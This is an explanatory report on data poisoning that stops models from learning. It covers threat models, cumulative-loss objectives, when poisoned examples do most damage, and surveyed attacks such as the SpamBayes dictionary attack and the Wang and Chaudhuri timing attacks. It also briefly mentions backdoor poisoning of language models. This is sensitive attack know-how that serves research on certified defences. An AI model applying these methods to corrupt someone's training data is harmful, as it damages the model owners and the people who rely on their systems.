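# Data poisoning that prevents a model from learning: attacks on cumulative training loss

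## What does an availability attack on training data try to do?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples, and the owner then trains the model in the ordinary way. Some attacks aim to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as making a scanner let one virus through, but availability poisoning aims to make the model generally useless. The term "availability" comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists availability, integrity and privacy as the three properties that an attack can violate. It describes an availability breakdown as interference with users' timely and reliable access to a system's services.

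An availability attack can corrupt the data so that training finishes but produces a bad model, or so that training never settles on a model at all. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### Training by gradient descent

Supervised training uses a dataset of example pairs $(x, y)$. The features $x$ describe an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of an email, and the label $y$ is the correct answer for that input. The model is a function $f(x, \theta)$, where the parameters $\theta$ are numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the label, often using the squared difference when the prediction is a number. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small across the dataset.

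The usual method of search is stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, which give the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A short step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. At step $t$ the procedure takes a small group of examples, the minibatch $\mathcal{B}^{(t)}$, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

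$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha^{(t)}}{|\mathcal{B}^{(t)}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}^{(t)}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),\, y\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha^{(t)}$ sets the length of the step. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. The parameters after a given step are an iterate, and the final iterate is the trained model. Training converges when further steps hardly change the parameters or the loss. Training runs can be very short. In one experiment from *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on 80 measurements of iris flowers for four epochs in minibatches of 20, a total of sixteen updates.

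A small example shows how a wrong label changes an update. Suppose the model $f(x,\theta) = \theta x$ is trained with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, starting at $\theta = 0$. The example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ gives a gradient of −4, so $\theta$ moves to 0.4, towards the correct value of 2. If an attacker changes the label to −2, the gradient becomes +4 and $\theta$ moves to −0.4. The next step starts from −0.4, and the model trains on the corrupted example again in the next epoch.

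### What a poisoner can change and know

The data affects training only through the sum of gradients in the update rule. That sum depends on which examples the dataset contains, their features and labels, and the order in which they arrive. An attacker can therefore add new examples, change the features of existing ones, or flip labels from right to wrong. An attack that changes features but leaves the labels correct is called a clean-label attack. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, notes that clean-label attacks are stealthier because each poisoned example still matches its label and so passes an inspection that would catch a flipped one.

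Researchers describe the attacker's power as a poisoning budget. In the bounded version that Sosnin and colleagues use, the attacker may modify up to $n$ examples, changing each feature by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives clean-label attacks, and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives attacks on labels alone. A less restrictive version lets the attacker replace up to $n$ examples entirely. Neither version includes reordering, which would leave every example intact but change which ones share a minibatch and which come last. Sosnin and colleagues hold the order fixed, with each poisoned example in the place of its original.

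How much training data an attacker can realistically poison depends on where the data comes from. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that an attacker can seldom edit an existing database but can often contribute to a growing one, such as the public repositories and honeypots that collect malware for training. For data scraped from the web, *SAGE* cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collections still pointed to. That is many images, but laboratory attacks tend to assume a much larger share. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger inject up to 10% in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021). Some clean-label attacks need to perturb most or all of the training set. In *Wild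 Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues consider this a very demanding assumption.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. The attacker that Sosnin and colleagues consider also knows the starting parameters, the order of the data and the parameter values at every step. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this, and may at most be able to send the model inputs and observe its outputs. In most black-box poisoning, according to Cinà and colleagues, the attacker gathers similar data, trains a surrogate model, computes the attack against the surrogate and relies on it also working against the real target. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case for a stated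 budget, and a system that withstands the worst case also withstands attackers who know less. A very damaging white-box attack, however, is weak evidence of what an attacker with less knowledge could achieve.

### Four aims

Cinà and colleagues illustrate poisoning attacks with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an untargeted attack, which they call indiscriminate, the poisoned examples shift the boundary between the two classes so that the model misclassifies stop signs in general. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular stop sign without changing its other answers. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any stop sign that carries a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a certain sticker, while it still classifies signs without the sticker correctly.

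Targeted and backdoor attacks need training to go well, because the owner must be satisfied enough with the model to use it. Untargeted damage is easier to notice. Cinà and colleagues note that a malicious contractor who trains a model for a client has little reason to cause such damage, because the client would check the model's accuracy and reject it. An owner who collects data from outside and trains in-house can run the same check. If the owner does, the attack only wastes computing and causes delay. It causes an outage only if the system retrains and redeploys itself without anyone checking the model.

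A fourth aim is to prevent training from converging. Sosnin and colleagues class this as a special case of untargeted attack, and it is untargeted in the sense that it doesn't single out any particular input. But the usual measure of untargeted damage is the finished model's error on test data, whereas convergence is a property of the training run, so they write the aim as a loss summed over all training steps. Test error doesn't show whether a run converged, because a run can converge on parameters that misclassify half of all inputs, or happen to stop at a usable model without ever converging.

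Older taxonomies classify attacks differently. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats availability and specificity as separate questions, so an availability attack can be targeted. For example, a merchant might want an intrusion detector to block one competitor's sales traffic. The later survey by Cinà and colleagues uses "indiscriminate" and "availability" as near-synonyms when describing poisoning attacks, and most recent work follows that usage.

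### The meanings of "denial of service"

Papers on machine learning use "denial of service" to mean different things. Sosnin and colleagues use it for attacks that aim to stop training from converging, so that the model cannot learn. Müller and colleagues use it for attacks that make the trained model too inaccurate to use, but their results show how loose that definition is. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the mean test accuracy of small neural networks on seven datasets fell from 96% to 90% under random label flips, and to 88% under an optimised attack. On the spam dataset, the optimised attack reduced accuracy from 88% to 79%. A spam filter that inaccurate is arguably unusable, but many of the other models would still be of some use.

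Papers differ in what they call these attacks. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which describes attacks through compromised training code rather than data, uses "denial of service" only when the final model is completely unusable. It calls stalled convergence "sabotage", which is meant to be subtle, with injected noise leaving the delivered model 1 to 3 percentage points below what it could have reached.

In work on language models, "availability attack" can refer to a backdoor that makes the model emit gibberish when a trigger appears in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. It can also refer to inputs that exhaust computing power at run time, such as the prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which push reasoning models into pathologically long deliberation. Sponge poisoning is a hybrid that corrupts training so that the finished model takes longer over each prediction. Cinà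 and colleagues mention it as an availability attack that could get past a check on accuracy.

This report covers only poisoning that prevents a model from learning or leaves the trained model too inaccurate to use. "Availability poisoning" covers both, and "denial-of-service poisoning" means availability poisoning that aims to stop training from converging.

### From spam filters to a general formulation

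The first poisoning attacks date from 2006 and came out of computer security, where Vassilev and colleagues trace them to systems that generate signatures for detecting worms. Spam filters followed. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. If $s_w$ is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ the share of the legitimate emails that do, the raw score of the word is

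$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

The attacker sends spam emails filled with words that are likely to appear in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these emails as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. In a training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails has a raw score of 0.09. After 101 attack emails that all contain the word, its score is 0.68. A rarer word, found in 5 legitimate emails and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.95. Words do not affect one another's scores, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so the attack works best when the emails include every possible word, which a dictionary approximates in practice.

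Nelson and colleagues built attack emails from either a dictionary of 98,568 English words or a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings. Adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter put so much legitimate mail under "spam" or "unsure" that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. The attack emails were only about 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because each was so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many word tokens as the entire original dataset.

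Biggio and colleagues used optimisation instead of a dictionary to construct poisoned data for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, with some allowance for examples on the wrong side. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other, and retrains the classifier with this point added. The attacker then computes how the loss on separate validation data would change if the point moved slightly, shifts the point in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and retrains, repeating these steps until the loss stops rising. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, Biggio and colleagues report runs in which a single such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate the mislabelled copy produced before it was moved. These were illustrative runs on very small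 training sets, and the results varied a good deal when the experiment was repeated with random samples. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic.

Neither attack interferes with convergence. SpamBayes finishes counting words normally, but with the wrong counts. The support vector machine attack depends on successful training, because it calculates the direction of each move from conditions that hold only at the optimal solution.

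The general formulation in the survey by Cinà and colleagues, which they trace to 2012, has the same dependence. It nests one optimisation problem inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the corruption that maximises the model's loss on clean validation data. In the inner problem, the learner finds the parameters that minimise the training loss on the corrupted dataset. Solving both together takes a lot of computation for large models, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question whether availability poisoning could seriously harm deep neural networks in practical settings. The inner problem also assumes that the learner reaches the minimum, which denial-of-service poisoning tries to prevent.

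## How is preventing convergence written as an attack objective?

An attacker can avoid assuming that training reaches a minimum by putting the training procedure itself into the optimisation problem. Sosnin and colleagues treat training as a function $M$ that takes a dataset and returns parameters. The starting parameters, the order of the data, the learning rates and the number of steps are all part of $M$, and its output is whatever the last step produces, converged or not. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the original dataset and $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of datasets that the attacker could turn it into, the usual poisoning problem is

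$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \in \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} \; J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)$$

A tilde marks anything the poison has affected. $J$ is the attacker's measure of success, such as the number of test examples the trained model misclassifies.

This problem allows for a run that never converges, but $J$ still depends only on the final iterate. Earlier definitions of denial of service share that limit. The attacker in the work of Müller and colleagues maximises the finished model's loss on validation data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the term for any attack that raises the overall test loss. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do describe the aim as preventing convergence, yet they write it as the final model's mean loss on $k$ examples, usually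 the original training set or part of it:

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \in \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{(i)}, M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Like test error, this value doesn't show whether training converged. The 2026 formulation instead adds up the loss over the whole run, using the attacker's version of the data rather than the original.

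### What the attacker may change

The poisoning budget determines which datasets belong to $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$. In the bounded version, if $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of examples that the attacker modifies, the limits for each example $i$ in it are:

$$\|x^{(i)} - \tilde{x}^{(i)}\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \|y^{(i)} - \tilde{y}^{(i)}\|_q \le \nu, \qquad |\mathcal{P}| \le n$$

The subscripts $p$ and $q$ specify how to measure the size of a change. Sosnin and colleagues set $p = \infty$, which measures the largest change to any single feature. For numerical labels they also set $q = \infty$. For class labels they set $q = 0$, which counts changed entries, so a label can be flipped if $\nu = 1$ but not if $\nu = 0$.

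With arbitrary substitution, the attacker removes a set of examples $\mathcal{S}$ and puts a set $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ of the same size in its place:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}} = (\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \tilde{\mathcal{S}}, \qquad |\mathcal{S}| = |\tilde{\mathcal{S}}| \le n$$

The new examples need not resemble the old ones, so $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ no longer apply. Their features must lie within a fixed range, such as the physical range of a sensor, or a single extreme value could have an unlimited effect. The 2024 version of this threat model let the attacker add or remove up to $n$ examples, which could change the size of the dataset. It also relied on the learner clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size. Substitution keeps the dataset size constant, so every poisoned run has the same number of steps and the same number of losses to add up.

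### Summing the loss over the run

Let $\mathcal{I}^{(t)}$ be the set of examples in the minibatch at step $t$, and let $T$ be the number of steps. For denial of service, Sosnin and colleagues have the attacker maximise the cumulative training loss:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^{(t)}} \mathcal{L}^{(t,i)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{(t,i)} = \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}, \tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)}),\, \tilde{y}^{(i)}\big)$$

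Here $\mathcal{L}^{(t,i)}$ is the learner's loss on example $i$ at step $t$, just before it updates the parameters. Sosnin and colleagues note that an attacker could instead target particular steps, such as those in the final epoch. They choose the full sum because it favours poison that impairs learning at every step, not only at the end. For their experiment, they describe the aim as maximising the average training loss. This is the same attack because the number of losses is constant, so dividing by it doesn't change which dataset is best for the attacker.

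The sum of the training losses depends on every iterate from $\tilde{\theta}^{(0)}$ to $\tilde{\theta}^{(T-1)}$ and also directly on the corrupted examples. It does not depend on the final iterate, because the learner computes each loss before the update. The sum therefore does not fit the usual problem, in which $J$ is a function of the final parameters. Two poisoned datasets could produce the same final model but have quite different totals.

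Research on online learning, where a model learns from a stream of data, drew the distinction between final-model and whole-run objectives earlier. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write $f(w)$ for the attacker's gain from a model with parameters $w$, for example the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the true distribution. In their "semi-online" setting the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, and in their "fully-online" setting

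$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

They justify the sum by noting that people use such models while they are still learning. A tool that predicts stock prices makes real forecasts throughout the stream, so its errors matter in themselves. In ordinary training nobody uses the intermediate models, so the sum used by Sosnin and colleagues is a way to express that learning went badly rather than a count of bad predictions made in actual use.

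Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, also score the model at every step, but they replace the fixed budget with a price. Their attacker turns each incoming example $z_t$ into $a_t$ and tries to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

The term $g_{\text{per}}$ is the penalty for altering the example, $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. One option for $g_{\text{nef}}$ is minus the distance between the current model and a good one. This rewards the attacker for keeping the two models apart, which resembles preventing learning. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, step 20 has about an eighth of the weight of step 0. Sosnin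 and colleagues' sum weights all steps equally.

Neither kind of sum measures convergence directly. Suppose a dataset pairs one input with the label 0 half the time and the label 1 the other half. With small steps, the model's prediction settles near 0.5, and each example then has a squared error of about 0.25. The cumulative loss keeps growing although the parameters hardly move, so a high total does not prove that training failed to converge. Maximising the total may still prevent convergence, and the optimal attack that Sosnin and colleagues computed did make the loss oscillate.

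### Recorded loss and clean loss

The learner computes the recorded training loss $\mathcal{L}^{(t,i)}$ from the attacker's features and label. This loss can be high for two opposite reasons. The poison may have damaged the model, so that it does badly on clean examples, or the model may have learned the real task well, so that its predictions differ from the false labels.

The clean loss avoids this ambiguity by scoring the same iterates on the original examples. For every example that the attacker left alone the two losses are equal, so the difference between the totals comes entirely from the modified ones:

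$$\text{recorded} - \text{clean} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{P}} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}, \tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)}), \tilde{y}^{(i)}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{(i)}, \tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)}), y^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Label flips can make this difference large. For classification, Sosnin and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where $m$ is the model's score in favour of the label and is negative when the model favours the other class. If $m$ is the score for the true label, flipping the label changes the loss to $\max(0, 1 + m)$. A model that is confidently right, with $m = 3$, has a clean loss of 0 on the example and a recorded loss of 4. A model that favours neither class, with $m = 0$, has a loss of 1 either way. The same flipped examples therefore add more to the recorded total when the model has learned the true labels than when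 it has learned nothing.

The recorded loss can still be useful as a bound. Steinhardt and colleagues consider an attacker who adds a poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_p$ to a clean set $\mathcal{D}_c$ and leaves the clean examples in place. Writing $L(\theta; \cdot)$ for the loss summed over a set, they use the fact that a loss is never negative:

$$L(\theta; \mathcal{D}_c) \le L(\theta; \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p)$$

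Any upper bound on the right-hand side is therefore also an upper bound on the clean loss. They point out that the two sides are close only if the model ends up fitting the poisoned examples well. The inequality also requires the original examples to stay in the dataset. In both threat models of Sosnin and colleagues, the attacker overwrites or removes original examples, so the recorded loss can be lower than the clean loss.

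Online-learning theorists also choose between these two measures. In a standard problem, a learner repeatedly decides how much to trust each of several experts, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) has an adversary alter the losses that the learner observes, but calculates regret from the true ones. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, calculates it from the corrupted losses. Ito explains that this is appropriate when the corruption affects the experts' predictions themselves, because the learner then actually suffers the corrupted losses. If the corruption affects only what the learner observes, the true losses should be used. Data poisoning is closer to the second case, because a false label changes what the learner receives but not the real task. By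 that reasoning, clean loss is the better measure of harm.

Ito also shows that the two versions of expected regret differ by at most $2C$, where $C$ is an upper bound on the total corruption. The two training totals have a similar limit if every individual loss lies between 0 and 1. Each modified example appears once per epoch, so the totals differ by at most $n$ times the number of epochs. Squared loss and hinge loss have no upper limit, so for them the gap also depends on how extreme the model's predictions and the attacker's changes can be.

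The recorded loss still has practical advantages. It is already part of the calculation, whereas a clean total requires computing a second loss for every modified example at every step. The model's owner can also monitor it, so it suits an attacker who wants training to look like a failure, though one who wants the model not to learn should care about the clean loss.

### Four objectives on one small run

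The following example is the author's own and comes from none of the papers. The model is a single number $w$, which is also its prediction. It starts at 0, all the true labels are 0, and training consists of four steps with one label each. At every step the learner moves $w$ halfway towards the label $y$:

$$w := w - 0.5\,(w - y)$$

This is gradient descent on the squared error $(w-y)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.25. Without poison, $w$ stays at 0 and every error is 0.

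Now the attacker changes the first label to 1. The parameter jumps to 0.5, and the three clean labels then reduce it to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The recorded squared errors are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0156, a total of 1.328. The first error comes only from the changed label, since $w$ was correct for the true one. No poison can raise the clean loss at the first step, because the learner has not yet made an update. The remaining 0.328 is real harm, because it is error on clean labels. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) includes a similar set-up, in which the learner receives shifted outcomes but the true outcomes determine its loss. Shifting an outcome adds a constant to the gradient the learner receives. Here, it changes the first gradient from 0 to −2.

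Suppose instead that the attacker changes all four labels to 1. The parameter then rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and finally 0.9375, close to the false label. The table gives the result of both attacks under four possible objectives. It uses squared error instead of the count of misclassified test examples because this model predicts a number, and the last step instead of the last epoch because the run is a single epoch.

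| Objective | Iterates it covers | Labels | First label changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test error | Final iterate only | True | 0.004 | 0.879 |
| Last-epoch training loss | Those in the last epoch | Attacker's | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Cumulative recorded loss | All before the final one | Attacker's | 1.328 | 1.328 |
| Cumulative clean loss | All before the final one | True | 0.328 | 1.578 |

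The recorded errors are the same at every step of both runs because $w$ halves its distance to the label it is approaching. In the second run, the cumulative recorded loss is also lower than the cumulative clean loss, which could not happen if the attacker had only added examples. The three extra changes turn a nearly correct model into a nearly useless one, but an attacker who maximises recorded loss, whether over the last epoch or the whole run, gains nothing from them.

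## Why does attacking every training step differ from attacking the final model?

The poisoned example that most damages the final model often differs from the one that does the most damage over the whole run. Suppose the attacker in the four-step example can change only one label from 0 to 1. The parameter $w$ stays at 0 until that step, jumps to 0.5, and then halves at every later step. The table gives the clean squared error after each update, so its totals include the final iterate, unlike the earlier totals.

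| Label changed | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 (final) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.332 |
| Second | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.328 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Changing the last label harms the final model 64 times as much as changing the first, so an attacker who wants a bad final model should change the last label. An attacker who wants a high cumulative loss should change the first label instead, though this does only a third more harm than changing the last.

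Late changes are even less useful under the sum that Sosnin and colleagues use. Changing the last label adds nothing to the clean total, because no later step measures the damaged model's loss. It raises the recorded total only through the error on the false label itself.

### How long a disturbance lasts

The halving is a case of a general rule. Take a loss that is quadratic in one parameter, with curvature $h$, meaning that the slope rises by $h$ for each unit the parameter moves. A gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $\rho = 1 - \alpha h$. In the example $h = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, so $\rho = 0.5$. If the poison at step $s$ displaces the parameter by $\delta$ and all later examples are clean, the displacement after step $t$ is $\delta\rho^{\,t-s}$. Its square at the end of training, and the sum of its squares over the run, are

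$$\delta^2\rho^{2(T-s)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta^2\sum_{t=s}^{T}\rho^{2(t-s)} = \delta^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2(T-s+1)}}{1-\rho^2}$$

Later clean steps shrink an early disturbance, but it enters the sum once for every step that remains.

For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the sum stays below $\delta^2/(1-\rho^2)$ and gets close to this limit if enough steps follow the disturbance. Training usually uses a small step size, so $\rho$ is close to 1. With $\rho = 0.99$, the limit is about 50 times the effect of a change at the last step, and in a run of 1,000 steps, a change anywhere in the first 800 reaches at least 98% of that limit. An attacker targeting the whole run therefore has to avoid the end of training, but gains little by acting at the very beginning instead of somewhat later.

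When the attacker can make several changes, their spacing also matters. Changing the first two labels in the example gives a total of 0.988, well above the 0.660 from adding their separate effects, because the second change moves the model before the effect of the first has faded, and the error is squared. Changing the first and last labels gives only 0.645. A measure with an upper limit can instead favour spreading the changes out. If the attacker counts misclassified examples, pushing the model further once it already gets an example wrong gains nothing, and the remaining changes may be more useful later, to keep the model where it is.

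### Decaying learning rates and repeated epochs

Most training lowers the learning rate as it goes on, which makes late examples weaker. Let the rate at step $t$ be $c/(ht)$ for some constant $c$. Poison that alters the gradient by $g$ at step $s$ moves the parameter by $cg/(hs)$, and each later step multiplies that displacement by $1 - c/t$. Since $\ln(1-c/t)$ is roughly $-c/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ from $s$ to $T$ is roughly $\ln(T/s)$, the displacement of the final model is

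$$\frac{cg}{hs}\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big) \;\approx\; \frac{cg}{h}\cdot\frac{s^{\,c-1}}{T^{\,c}}$$

The influence of step $s$ is therefore proportional to $s^{c-1}$. If $c = 1$, every step has the same influence, and the learner in the one-number example computes the average of its labels. Late steps matter more if $c$ is above 1, and early steps matter more if $c$ is below 1. At $c = 0.5$, for example, step 4 has about ten times the influence of step 400. When $c$ is below 1, the start of training is the best place to attack under both objectives.

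Repetition also weakens the contrast. A poisoned example returns in every epoch, so the attacker cannot confine it to the start of training. If the learner repeats the four labels for many epochs with the first one changed, $w$ settles into a cycle of 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067. Changing the last label instead produces the same cycle, but each epoch ends at 0.533. The clean total is 0.378 per epoch either way, while the final squared error is 0.004 with the first label changed and 0.284 with the last. Position still matters a lot for the final model here, but only because the steps are so large. If an entire epoch of clean steps shrinks a disturbance only slightly, position within the epoch hardly matters under either objective, and the attacker can only choose which examples to corrupt and how.

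### Early influence in neural networks

In a model with many parameters, curvature is a matrix, the Hessian $H$, and in a neural network it changes during training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate how much the final model's loss on a validation example $v$ would change if training skipped the example $z$ at step $s$ alone:

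$$\alpha^{(s)}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_v(\theta^{(T)})^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\big(I-\alpha^{(t)}H^{(t)}\big)\Big]\nabla\mathcal{L}_z(\theta^{(s-1)})$$

This is the one-parameter rule with matrices in place of numbers. The approximation goes back to Hara and colleagues, whom *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits with introducing influence at a particular step. Wang and colleagues add up the gradients in a minibatch instead of averaging them, and if an example appears in several epochs, they sum its effects. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits for three epochs, the resulting ranking of examples agreed closely with the results of retraining without each one.

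They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of a text collection called the Pile, and measured each batch's influence on the final model, divided by its learning rate. Influence was very high in a brief opening phase, dropped to a long low stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. The opening peak does not fit the simple picture in which early disturbances fade. They attribute it to gradients that are large at first and shrink quickly, so later steps do not undo the early ones. The gradual rise does fit that picture, since later data, especially similar data, makes earlier examples redundant.

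*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) makes the related point that an example that helps a neural network learn "dog" early on may later hurt its ability to tell a poodle from a terrier. Neither work involved an attacker, but they suggest that for a network trained from scratch, the start of training could be a good time to attack even if only the final model matters.

### Running cost and terminal cost

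Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, has a standard way of separating harm during a process from harm at its end. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, applies it to poisoning. The system is the learner, its state is the current model $\theta_t$, and the attacker steers it by choosing each training example $u_t$. The attacker minimises

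$$g_T(\theta_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(\theta_t, u_t)$$

The first term is the terminal cost, which depends only on the system's final state. The terms in the sum are running costs, which add up over the steps leading to that state.

For a learner that updates one example at a time, Zhu usually puts the harm in the terminal cost, for instance as the distance between the final model and one the attacker wants. The running cost then measures the attacker's effort, such as how far each example departs from its clean version. This objective targets the final model and penalizes tampering. An objective that targets the whole run puts the harm in the running cost instead. For example, the denial-of-service attack of Sosnin and colleagues has no terminal cost, and its running cost is the negative of the recorded loss. It limits effort with a fixed budget rather than a penalty.

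Zhu's paper also contains a case where the running cost includes the harm. The target is a bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the reward. The attacker incurs a penalty in every round in which the bandit does not choose the attacker's preferred option, and there need not be a terminal cost. Like the stock-price tool, a bandit is in use while it learns.

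### Where the best attacks strike

Wang and Chaudhuri tested both objectives on the same learners, which gives the most direct evidence about timing. Their victim is a linear classifier trained by logistic regression on a stream of 400 examples, each seen once. The attacker knows the entire stream, including its order, and may replace up to $K$ examples with any others whose features lie between −1 and 1. They measured harm as classification error, either of the final model or summed over the run. To save computation, they included only every tenth model in the sum.

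Classification error changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The logistic loss is smooth, but an attacker who maximises it can get stuck at a classifier that always gives the same answer. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore reverse every label in a validation set and have the attacker minimise the loss on the reversed labels, which in effect teaches the model the opposite task. Negating both an example's features and its label leaves the update unchanged, so the attacker can keep the labels fixed and search over features alone. The chain rule gives the effect of each example on every later model as a product of matrices, one per training step.

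Trying every set of $K$ positions would take far too long, so they propose three ways to narrow the search:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient and adjusts it slightly, until it has altered $K$ examples or stops improving.
- The Interval attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive examples and keeps the best block.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends a share $\alpha$ of its budget on the first examples and spaces the rest evenly over the remaining stream. It tries shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and uses the best.

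They ran these on a synthetic mixture of two Gaussians, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, sandals and boots from Fashion MNIST, and emails from Spambase. The learning rate stayed at $\eta_0$, decayed slowly as $\eta_0/\sqrt{t}$, or decayed quickly as $\eta_0/(\lambda t)$, where $\lambda = 0.4$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The table shows where most of the altered examples lay and, for Teach-and-Reinforce, the most common value of $\alpha$.

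| Learning rate | Objective | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Constant | Whole run | Start or spread out | Start | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Slow decay | Whole run | Start or spread out | Start | 0 or 0.75 |
| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Fast decay | Whole run | Start | Start | 0.75 |

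The double entries reflect differences between datasets. On the synthetic data and Spambase, the Incremental attack concentrated its changes at the start, and Teach-and-Reinforce did best with the larger share. On the two image datasets, the Incremental attack's changes were more spread out, and Teach-and-Reinforce did better with the smaller share.

When the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly, changing the objective moved the Interval attack from one end of the stream to the other. When the rate decayed fast, changing the objective made no difference, as the rule for decaying rates would suggest. With the weight penalty's curvature of 0.4 alone, $c$ equals $\eta_0$, which was 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the dataset. The data would have to raise the total curvature to 4 or 2, respectively, before late examples mattered more.

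Under slow decay, the attacks on the final model targeted the end of training, which fits this explanation less obviously. With $\eta_0 = 0.1$ and only the penalty's curvature, step 1 would have about four times the influence of step 400 on the final model. But the logistic loss adds curvature of up to a quarter of the squared length of the feature vector, and a total curvature of about 0.8 is enough to make step 400 more influential than step 1.

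The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally the strongest against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was generally the strongest over the whole run. This supports the idea that an attacker targeting the whole run needs to establish a bad model and then maintain it. On every dataset except the synthetic one, the new attacks were highly effective and did more damage than label flipping or an attack that ignored the order of the data.

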